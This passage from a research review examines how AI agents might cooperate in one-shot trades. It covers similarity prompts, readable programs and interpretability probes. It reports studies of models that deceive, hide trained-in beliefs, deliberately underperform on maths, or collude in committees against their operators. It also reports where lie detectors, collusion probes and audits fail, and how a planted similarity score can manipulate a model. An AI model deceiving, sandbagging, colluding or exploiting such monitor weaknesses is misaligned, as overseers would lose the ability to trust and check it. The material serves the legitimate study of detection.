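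The cooperative equilibrium can therefore survive learning once the agents are near it. However, this result depended heavily on the preparation, and the gains from cooperation were larger than in Alder and Birch's swap. The networks also practised against random opponents rather than ones trained to exploit them. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that this may leave a network too willing to cooperate with partners that are not similar enough.

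### Telling language models that they are alike

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told language models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, rather than training them. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and were instructed to maximize their own points.

The team's theory predicts a similarity threshold of 50 per cent. Suppose both players plan to hold back and Alder considers shipping instead. If the similarity is s, Birch makes the same switch with probability s and otherwise keeps to its plan. Alder then expects 2s from shipping and 1 from holding back, so it ships when s is above one half. Lewis's threshold for the same payoffs is 75 per cent, but it applies to the chance that the two choices match. A partner that copies you half the time and otherwise chooses at random matches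 you 75 per cent of the time.

Six of the nine models behaved roughly as predicted. They always defected at 0 per cent similarity, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time when told the similarity was 80 per cent, but never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose roughly at random.

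Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score came from. The source made little difference, even when it was a series of coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was random. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognized random scores as noise, but when such a score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated in roughly a quarter of cases and Gemma in roughly two thirds.

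Letting the models judge similarity did not solve this. The team first compared pairs of models by how often they gave the same answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The similarity scores were low, so the models nearly always defected and earned 1.02 on average. When each model instead rated its partner after seeing the partner's answers and reasoning, the ratings were much higher and the average payoff rose to 1.62. Two models both benefit if they both overestimate their similarity. But the same mistake would lead a model to cooperate with a defector, and anyone who can write a similarity score into a model's prompt can exploit it.

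These results come mostly from small or inexpensive models that made each decision ten times. They are good evidence that a similarity score can change what a language model does, but they give little reason to think the model checks whether the score means anything.

### Preferences that others sometimes see

In evolutionary models, players' preferences can change over time. In the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt helped to develop, players act on their preferences, and material payoffs determine which preferences spread. The earlier agent with a satisfaction worth 1.5 would consider that satisfaction when choosing how to act, but only the goods it received would affect whether its preferences spread. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied cases in which players observe each other's preferences only some of the time.

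In a small version of the model with the usual payoffs, two players who meet see each other's preferences with probability v, and otherwise neither sees anything. A share x of the population has the cooperative preference, and everyone else is selfish and never ships. Cooperators ship to partners they see are cooperative and don't ship to partners they see are selfish. The result depends on whether cooperators ship when they see nothing.

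If cooperators hold back, each earns 1 + vx, while a selfish player earns 1. Cooperative preferences then spread however rarely players see each other, even if hardly anyone has them at first. But cooperators miss most of the available gains. When v is 0.2, each earns only 1.2 even if everyone is a cooperator.

If they ship, a cooperator earns 2x + v(1 − x), and a selfish player earns 1 + 2x(1 − v). Cooperators do better only when v(1 + x) > 1, which is Gauthier's inequality with p = 1 and q = 1 − v. Even when nearly everyone is cooperative, players have to see each other more than half the time for cooperators to do better.

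The agent with a satisfaction of 1.5 ships to a stranger only if the chance of getting goods in return is above two thirds. With v at 0.2, agents like this would spread while they were rare and cautious. If they started trusting strangers once they passed two thirds of the population, selfish players would earn more and the agents' share would fall again. It would hover around two thirds, much as the share of Frank's cooperators hovered around 75 per cent.

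### When mimicry has a price

The selfish players in this example cannot disguise themselves. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2020) let players' ability to detect others' preferences and misrepresent their own evolve alongside those preferences. What players see is therefore a result of the model rather than an assumption.

Suppose cooperators normally see everyone's preferences, but a mimic can give up k units of payoff to try to look cooperative. The disguise works with probability m, and when it fails, the partner withholds cooperation. A lone mimic among cooperators earns 1 + 2m − k, while the cooperators earn 2, so the cooperators do better if k is greater than 2m − 1. If the disguise works 80 per cent of the time, k must exceed 0.6.

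A cleverer mimic would ship honestly whenever its partner detected it. If the partner can rely on this and ships as well, the mimic earns 2 + m − k, so the disguise has to reduce its payoff by more than m, or 0.8 in this example. Cooperative preferences can therefore survive this kind of mimic if the disguise takes away more than 1 for each successful deception, since each one gains the mimic 1.

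Cooperators can keep out a few mimics more easily than they can recover once mimics are common. If the simpler kind of mimic gives up 0.7 of its payoff for a disguise that works 80 per cent of the time, it earns 1.9 when it is rare, which is less than cooperators earn. But mimics hurt cooperators more than they hurt each other. Both groups earn 1.1 when mimics make up half the population, and mimics earn more than cooperators when their share is larger.

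This calculation assumes that cooperators never grow suspicious. At an even split, only 56 per cent of the partners who look cooperative are cooperative, so an agent that ships only when that chance is above two thirds would already have stopped. Stopping would protect it from mimics, but honest partners would also lose its business. Heller and Mohlin describe the deception in their model as very powerful, and suggest that a future version could have players draw correct inferences from signals that others may be faking.

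### Who pays for a misreading

A reader that wrongly accepts a defector bears the loss itself. But if Birch's agent wrongly rejects Alder's honest agent, which has decided to ship, Alder gets 0 instead of 2, while Birch keeps both batches and gets 3.

Capraro and Halpern's model has no false alarms, so only a player who considers cheating faces uncertainty. We can add false alarms by supposing that, with probability f, Birch reacts to a change of plan that Alder never made. The condition for cooperating then becomes (α − f)βb ≥ c. Because false alarms lower an honest player's expected payoff, Alder should stop cooperating once f exceeds about 0.24, with α at 0.8 and β at 0.9.

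In the similarity model, both companies face the same risk of a bad reading, but each bad reading hurts only one of them. At the best equilibrium with bell-curve noise, each company ships and gets nothing back in a quarter of all deals. In the evolutionary example, by contrast, two players either both see each other or both fail to. When two cautious cooperators fail to see each other, both keep their goods and each loses 1. When a trusting cooperator meets an unseen selfish player, only the cooperator loses. A mimic gives up some payoff to disguise itself even if the disguise fails, but its victims lose only when the disguise works.

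These differences affect who has a reason to make the reading more accurate. Two cautious cooperators would both gain from reading each other more accurately. But in a simultaneous swap, a reader that wrongly rejects an honest partner earns 1 more than if it had read correctly, so in a single deal it has no financial reason to correct that mistake.

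## Language models that exchange readable programs

Players can avoid some misreadings by letting a short program decide for them and showing its text to the other side. Danielson's players worked this way, but they could get stuck waiting for each other, and two programs could behave the same way but have different text. Computer scientists have since found several ways around both problems. Language models can now write such programs and read the ones they receive, so researchers can also test how cooperation works in practice.

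### Cooperating with an exact copy

The standard version of the idea comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004). Tennenholtz had in mind software that acts for a user, such as the proxies that bid on eBay. Each player submits a program that can read the others as text files, and a computer runs them all. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player gains by submitting a different one.

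Tennenholtz's example program for the prisoner's dilemma compares the two files. It ships if they are identical and holds back otherwise. If Alder and Birch both submit this program, both ship and earn 2. If Birch submits anything else, Alder's program holds back and Birch earns at most 1, so Birch has no reason to switch.

Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone, which is 1 in the swap. An even swap meets this condition, as do lopsided deals and mutual defection. Readable programs therefore make cooperation possible but do not guarantee it.

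The equilibrium is also fragile. If Birch's programmer renames one variable, the files no longer match and both programs hold back, although they still follow the same rule. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but would then have to judge every partner in advance.

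### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which ships to its partner if it finds a mathematical proof that the partner will ship to it, and otherwise holds back. When two FairBots meet, both ship. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, even though each one's move depends on the other's and it might seem that both could just as well hold back.

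Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove the sentence "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then it can also prove X.

Let X be the statement that both programs ship. If X had a proof, each FairBot would find it and ship, making X true. The system can prove this implication from the text of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove X, so both FairBots find a proof and ship.

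The reasoning behind the theorem is short and uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then both programs ship."

1. Suppose that L has a proof.
2. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has a proof.
3. Putting this together with L, it can prove that both programs ship.
4. If there is a proof that both ship, both FairBots find it and ship.
5. So if L has a proof, both programs ship. This is L itself, so these steps have just proved L.
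6. L therefore has a proof, and both programs ship.

The result depends on what the program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also consider a mirror image of FairBot that ships unless it can prove that its partner will hold back. The same reasoning leads two such programs to prove that both hold back, and they earn 1 each. When the mirror image meets a FairBot with the same limit on the length of its proofs, it ships and gets nothing in return. Duclaux and colleagues proved this by noting that swapping "ship" and "hold back" turns one program into the other, and any proof into another of equal length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves, and since FairBot never ships to a partner that holds back, the mirror image must be the one that ships.

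FairBot is safe in this way as long as its formal system proves only true statements. It also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages. But like Danielson's conditional cooperator, it ships to partners that would have shipped anyway. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot adds a test much like the reciprocal cooperator's. It ships only if it can also prove that its partner would hold back against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and exploits unconditional cooperators.

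A real program can't search for a proof forever, so Andrew Critch adapted Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). But a longer search doesn't help if the partner is too complicated to prove anything about. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that proving what a large neural network will do may be difficult or impossible.

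### Running the other program

Running a program is easier than proving things about it, but two programs that always run each other never finish. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates how its partner would respond to it, then copies that response.

If both companies submit this program, Alder's may run Birch's, which may run Alder's again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain by shipping. Every earlier run in the chain then copies that move, so both companies always ship. If ε is 0.05, a chain contains 20 runs on average. The program resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

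To see why Birch has no reason to submit something else, suppose that its program ships with probability x. Alder's program then ships with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. Shipping takes 1 from the sender and gives 2 to the receiver, so Birch expects

1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)x] − x = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

If ε is below one half, Birch's payoff rises with x, so Birch does best by always shipping, which earns 2. With ε at 0.05, a program that never ships earns 1.10, while Alder earns 0.95. Alder gives up 0.05 against a defector in return for a program that always finishes when it runs against another of the same kind. Oesterheld (2022) notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* that the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

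With three players, the method fails when ε is small. A program that simulates two others starts two new simulations, each of which may start two more, and the number grows without end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation are left. Each simulated program receives a shortened list, so it always has fewer levels left than the program simulating it.

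### Paying to simulate

Simulation may also cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 savings. If the AI is honest, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it isn't, the company takes everything. She can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do.

In the cooperative equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI five times in six and otherwise trusts it blindly, while the company uses a dishonest AI 7 per cent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. In another equilibrium, the company usually cheats and Alice walks away without simulating the AI.

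One-sided simulation can't help Alder and Birch if they move at the same time, because a simulator that picks its best reply will hold back no matter what it learns. It can help if Alder moves first and can either ship or call off the deal, which leaves both companies with 1. Suppose simulating lowers Alder's payoff by c and Birch's agent is dishonest with probability d. Alder's expected payoff is 2(1 − d) if it ships without simulating and 2(1 − d) + d − c if it simulates first, so the two are equal when d = c. Birch's agent earns 2 if it is honest. If it is dishonest, it earns 3 when Alder ships without simulating and 1 when Alder simulates, so honesty and dishonesty earn the same on average when Alder simulates half the time.

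If c is 0.1, one agent in ten is therefore dishonest and Alder earns 1.8. Making simulation easier, which lowers c, doesn't make Alder simulate more often, but it does make cheating rarer. If c is above 0.5, Alder would rather not deal at all. Birch would then have a reason to make its agent easier to check, a possibility that *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) raises.

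Being easy to simulate can also do harm. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two partners put their profits in an account that one of them protects with a password. If the other partner can simulate the choice of password, it can steal the money, so the partnership never starts. Simulation also fails if the company hands over fake code or changes the code later, or if the agent can tell a simulation from a real deal.

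### Can language models read strategic code?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read programs before having a model write its own. Their test, SPARC, uses 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model sees a program's code and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates.

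Because names such as "TitForTat" could reveal the answer, the researchers made a masked version without comments or informative class names, and an obfuscated version in which every name is a meaningless string. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the twelve models. The researchers told all the models except the two reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to reason step by step.

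| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The stronger models scored only slightly lower without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Step-by-step reasoning had a much larger effect, raising Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40.2 to 79.7 per cent. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

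These scores look high enough for reliable agents to do better than defectors. If a reader correctly identified 88 per cent of each kind of program, then in an evenly split population playing a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, reliable agents would earn 1.38 on average and defectors 1.12. But the scores do not show how the errors divide between reliable and unreliable programs. SPARC also classifies programs slightly differently from how a trading partner would. It counts a reciprocal cooperator as uncooperative because that program defects on an unconditional cooperator, even though it would cooperate with a FairBot. The library also contains no programs written to fool a reader.

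### Cooperative, deceptive and selfish instructions

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 play against each other by writing Python programs. They told each copy to act as one of three types of player. Payoff maximizers had to score as highly as possible, cooperative players had to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponents, and deceptive players had to mislead their opponents where that helped, including through how their code looked.

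Each pair of models played ten stages, and the researchers repeated each match-up ten times. In every stage, each model wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A program could read its opponent's current code while playing, but the model that wrote it could see only the opponent's code from the previous stage. The models also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

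All three versions generally scored best against the cooperative one. The payoff-maximizing and deceptive versions exploited it only moderately, and the deceptive version did not do much better than its opponents. GPT-4o classified the tactics in each program. The cooperative version mostly defended itself against its opponent's tricks and sometimes copied its opponent's code. The deceptive version attempted exploitation most often and was the only one to use feints with any frequency.

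The researchers tested which instructions would spread by letting each version's share of a population grow when it scored above average. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple variants of tit for tat, which works because each program plays ten rounds. In a single deal, there would be no earlier moves to respond to. The experiments are therefore better evidence that language models can write sensible strategies than that readable code makes them cooperate. One model also wrote every program, so other models might behave differently.

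### When the code is only partly visible

Duclaux and colleagues studied single prisoner's dilemmas in which programs see each other imperfectly. The players are eight formal programs, including one like FairBot, rather than language models. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, each 1 less than the 4, 3, 1 and 0 of the earlier game.

Each program receives the probability that its partner is each of the eight programs. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is above a set caution threshold. The researchers varied the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removes, from none to all.

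When programs needed a probability of at least 0.5, full cooperation became possible once a signal about behaviour removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty. At a caution level of 0.8, the signal had to remove 48 per cent, and at 1 it had to remove all of it. Every simulated population ended up cooperating fully above these thresholds, and none did below them. The exact figures depend on the choice of programs, but more cautious agents clearly need better information. Duclaux and colleagues also warn that AI agents assigned to check each other's work could use the same information to collude.

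They also prove a limit that applies to any set of programs. If each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, and players don't pick their programs at random, then the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both sides defect, even if each can see a lot of the other's program but not the part that determines its move.

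### Delegating to a small program

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, the submitted program is completely readable, but the model that wrote it isn't. Birch can read every line of Alder's program and still not know why Alder's model wrote it or what the model will write next time. This may not matter for a single deal. If the program alone gives the order to the warehouse and the model can no longer interfere, Birch only needs to know what the program will do, even if the model is unreliable.

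This suggests a way for two models to cooperate even if neither can be read. They negotiate in ordinary language, agree on a few lines of code, and let the code decide. Even Tennenholtz's program would work. It is fragile because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, and strangers who write it separately are unlikely to produce identical files, but two models that are already talking can send each other the file. If either submits anything else, the other's program will not cooperate. A short program is also easier to test than a language model, and perhaps easier to verify formally, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try formal verification.

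However, the program must control the goods. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the power to carry out their decisions. If Alder's model can cancel the order afterwards, or swap the program after Birch has read it, it can defect without changing anything Birch sees. Duclaux and colleagues' limit then applies, and Birch should hold back. Birch therefore needs evidence that the program it read is the one running, and that nothing else can instruct the warehouse.

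Some agreements also can't be written in a few lines of code. A program can check whether a batch has left the warehouse, but deciding whether the cable is good enough or whether a late delivery was excusable may take judgment. Alder could let the program ask a language model about such cases, but whether Alder ships would then depend on the model's answer. The same problem arises if the program is a prompt for a language model, which Cooper and colleagues mention as a possible form of program game. Birch can read the prompt but also has to know how the model will respond to it.

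## Reading a language model's dispositions from its internal states

People can read a short program line by line, but a language model's decisions come from billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, look for patterns in a model's internal activity that show what the model treats as true or is about to do. If Birch's engineers could run Alder's model themselves, these patterns might help them accept reliable models more often than unreliable ones. If they did, Alder's model would be translucent in Gauthier's sense.

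### From activations to a verdict

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that turns such a list into a single score.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 5) when the model was honest and (6, 3) when it lied. Subtracting the honest averages from the lying ones gives (4, −2), which is a direction in activation space. To score a reply, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. The average honest reply scores −2 and the average lie scores 18. A new reply with activations (5, 4) scores 12. If the cutoff is 8, halfway between the two average scores, the probe flags the new reply as a lie.

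Many real probes choose the direction by logistic regression, a statistical method, but they work in much the same way. Someone first has to supply examples labelled "honest" and "lie", and the probe learns whatever separates the two groups. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers in 2023 to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that such probes failed on changes as simple as adding a "not". The probes may have learned something that only correlated with truth in their training examples.

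Researchers usually report a probe's recall (the share of lies it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of honest replies it flags). If Birch accepts every agent the probe doesn't flag, its acceptance rate is 1 minus the false alarm rate, and its false acceptance rate is 1 minus the recall.

Two other measures combine both kinds of error. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.5 on either measure. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still make many mistakes at the cutoff Birch uses.

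### Reading current thoughts

Birch might want to know an agent's intention for this deal or its standing disposition. If the agent is a language model, Birch can also look for a current thought, which is whatever the model is representing at the moment, such as the fact that its last sentence was false. Activations exist only while the model is processing text, so a disposition that nothing has triggered may leave no trace in them.

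In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describe a way to read a model's current thoughts. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026) by measuring how each activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache place these concepts in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

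Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the finding by contrasting thoughts that people can report with the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The contrast suggests a limit on what Birch can learn from the lens. During a negotiation, the lens might reveal that Alder's model is considering keeping both batches. But if the model would cheat only after a partner has visibly committed itself, it need not represent the idea of keeping both batches in an ordinary negotiation.

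Lie detectors also read a model's current state. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, using the activations of a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the cutoff. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive replies.

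For Birch, this correction would raise the false acceptance rate from at most 0.04 to 0.27 and leave the acceptance rate at 0.99. The ratio of the acceptance rate to the false acceptance rate would fall from about 25 to 3.7. When half the population is reliable, this ratio must exceed 3 for reliable agents to do better than unreliable ones. Reliable agents would therefore still have a slightly higher payoff, 1.36 against 1.27, if the probe did as well in real deals as in the test.

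Probes often do worse on lies unlike those they learned from. Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built a collection called Liars' Bench (2025) to test this, and Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors scored near chance in many of its settings. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one setting in which a model denies knowing an answer because the user has stated a harmful purpose, and another in which it claims the opposite of its established description of itself. By contrast, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe whose training lies were all about the locations of cities and told by a model instructed to deceive.

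*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same problem in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of example they were trained on. But a probe trained on one unusual kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on a set of five other types of truth, so it tended to rank truths and lies the wrong way round. Probes trained on all the types at once scored high on all of them. Birch could also train on many types at once, but this would only work for the kinds of lie it had thought to include.

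Cooney and colleagues asked whether detectors also work on lies that come from a model's training rather than its instructions. This is hard to test, because a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it. They surveyed seven families of earlier test models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 models that wrote about a hidden belief or behaviour in their private reasoning but denied it when asked. One kind believed the user was a woman and chose feminine word forms when asked to translate into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another kind deliberately did badly on maths questions in English.

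The table shows median balanced accuracy for three detectors. The first follows Goldowsky-Dill's method. The second uses the model's activations while it answers a question about whether it lied. The third is a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
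| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only replies where that reasoning showed the hidden belief. If the "Did you lie?" probe had the 1 per cent false alarm rate that the researchers aimed for, its score of 0.65 means that it missed about 69 per cent of the lies. Its ratio would then be about 1.4, which is too low for reliable cooperation to be advantageous in any population.

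These detectors could still help Birch learn about a disposition. The researchers asked each model directly about its hidden behaviour, and Birch could similarly ask Alder's model whether it would ever keep a partner's goods. The probe would read a current thought, whether the model believes its answer is false, but the answer would be about a disposition. This works only if the model knows what it would do. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model to have bad goals that it could not report even if it were honest.

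### Reading intentions

The best evidence on intentions comes from groups of models that secretly work together against their operator's interests. The reader's task resembles Birch's, since both involve telling which agents will join a scheme. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), probes on four open models reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the main test.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, noticed that every colluder in such tests had an instruction to collude and no honest agent did, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. They simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. Some agents received a secret brief telling them to steer the group towards the option the evidence did not support. Others received the same brief with a note saying they had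 decided not to follow it.

A probe trained in the original way could not tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. Mohsin and Rahman then trained two better ones. The instruction probe learned to separate colluders from many kinds of innocent agent, including refusers. The decision probe learned from agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to join. The table gives their AUROC scores:

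| Comparison | Instruction probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, with the brief removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents that chose to join or refuse | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The instruction probe lost most of its accuracy when the brief was absent from the text, so it was mainly detecting the brief. It also flagged 59 per cent of the groups whose members received the brief but never acted on it. The decision probe lost less accuracy, which shows that an agent's activations contain information about its choice.

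The trace is still too weak to give a usable reading. With the cutoff set for a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the decision probe caught only 45 per cent of attempts at collusion before the vote, and more training examples did not improve it. These figures are for whole committees, but if Birch's reader did equally well on single agents, its ratio would be 1.8. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, that is too low even when almost everyone is reliable.

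Mohsin and Rahman also trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights and removed the brief. A trained goal is closer to a disposition, although they tested these agents only while the agents were acting on it. Both probes ranked them well above agents trained to coordinate honestly, with scores of 0.995 and 0.93, but the probes' cutoffs no longer worked well. The instruction probe flagged every group with the trained goal, but also 21 to 28 per cent of the groups without it. The decision probe raised no false alarms, but caught only 14 per cent of the groups with the goal.

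The researchers' probe had an AUROC of 0.50 on another team's records of agents that had colluded without being instructed to. A simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because those agents had discussed their scheme openly.

### Reading traits in games

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, aim to capture more lasting traits, such as sycophancy and "evil". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a description of a trait in ordinary language. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations when its replies show the trait and when they don't. Engineers can use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present, add it to the activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

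Few researchers have applied such methods to cooperation, and those who have mostly used small open models. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B by comparing its activations on 50 moral dilemmas under prompts that encouraged either altruism or self-interest. They then had the model play one-shot games. Altruistic prompts raised its score along the vector, but the score was about the same with selfish prompts as with none, so it did not reveal whether the model had been told to be selfish.

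Changing the activations had a clearer effect. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone else. The model gave $15 on average, but up to $55 when Sun and Zhang added the altruism vector. They also added a forgiveness vector in a game where the other player had previously betrayed the model's trust. The model's replies then sounded more forgiving, but it took fewer chances on that player, so a reader relying on the wording would have misjudged its behavior.

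Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested whether such a direction carries over to new situations. They found the direction by comparing generous and selfish play in the Dictator Game, then used it in a Trust Game, where an investor hands over money in the hope that the partner will return some. The model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its money, but it invested 43.2 per cent when they pushed its activations in the generous direction and 2.8 per cent when they pushed the other way. The same changes had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles. This is the best evidence so far that a model has something like a general tendency to be generous, although they did not test whether its unaltered activations predict how it plays.

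In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play the prisoner's dilemma itself for 50 rounds. Three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves when they had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers relabelled the choices "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. These models were reacting to the word "Cooperate" more than to the payoffs, so an apparent cooperative disposition might disappear if Alder's orders said "ship" and "hold back".

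In the smaller Llama-3-8B, the researchers found a direction that controlled the choice. Changing the model's value along it at a single layer raised the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925. But when they repeated the search with fresh prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction, and setting the model's value along that one in the same way had little effect. Llama-3-8B also cooperated 2 per cent of the time in the named game, and 100 per cent of the time when the same payoffs came without the name and it always gave its most likely answer. The researchers' layer-by-layer readings looked the same in both cases, so Birch could not have used them to tell whether the model would cooperate.

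Altruism is also not an ideal trait to look for, because an unconditional cooperator might score very high on it and a reciprocal cooperator rather low, although the reciprocal cooperator is safer to field. Conditional cooperation is a pattern of responses to different partners, so no single score can capture it. Sun and Zhang found that a model's own altruism and its expectation of altruism in others correspond to partly separate directions, and a constrained maximizer's choice depends on both. To recognize a constrained maximizer, Birch would have to present Alder's model with reliable and unreliable partners and see how its activations and orders changed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos came closest to doing this. They showed Llama-3-8B invented records of earlier rounds in which the other player had either always cooperated or always defected. A probe could perfectly distinguish the two kinds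 of record from the model's activations, yet the model favoured defecting in all 100 cases. The three larger models did respond to their partners. When they answered without reasoning first, they always cooperated with each other but almost always defected when paired with Llama-3-8B. However, the evidence for this difference comes from the models' moves, not their activations.

### Searching for a planted disposition

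Auditors look more broadly for unusual tendencies in a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model and asked teams to find it. One technique from that work makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it was trained to hide when speaking as the assistant.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to confess it. Another language model investigated each one and made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

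The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0 per cent with its best tool. That tool did not use the target model's activations. It had another model write many different opening passages, which the target then continued as plain text. Tools that read or changed the activations helped with some models, but made no difference or reduced success with others. One of these, which pushed models towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

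Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples. Birch probably wouldn't know how Alder's model had learned its behaviour.

AuditBench comes closer to testing for standing dispositions than the lie detectors do, because many of its planted behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. But every model in it has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would accuse a model that has none. Birch needs that number to work out its acceptance rate.

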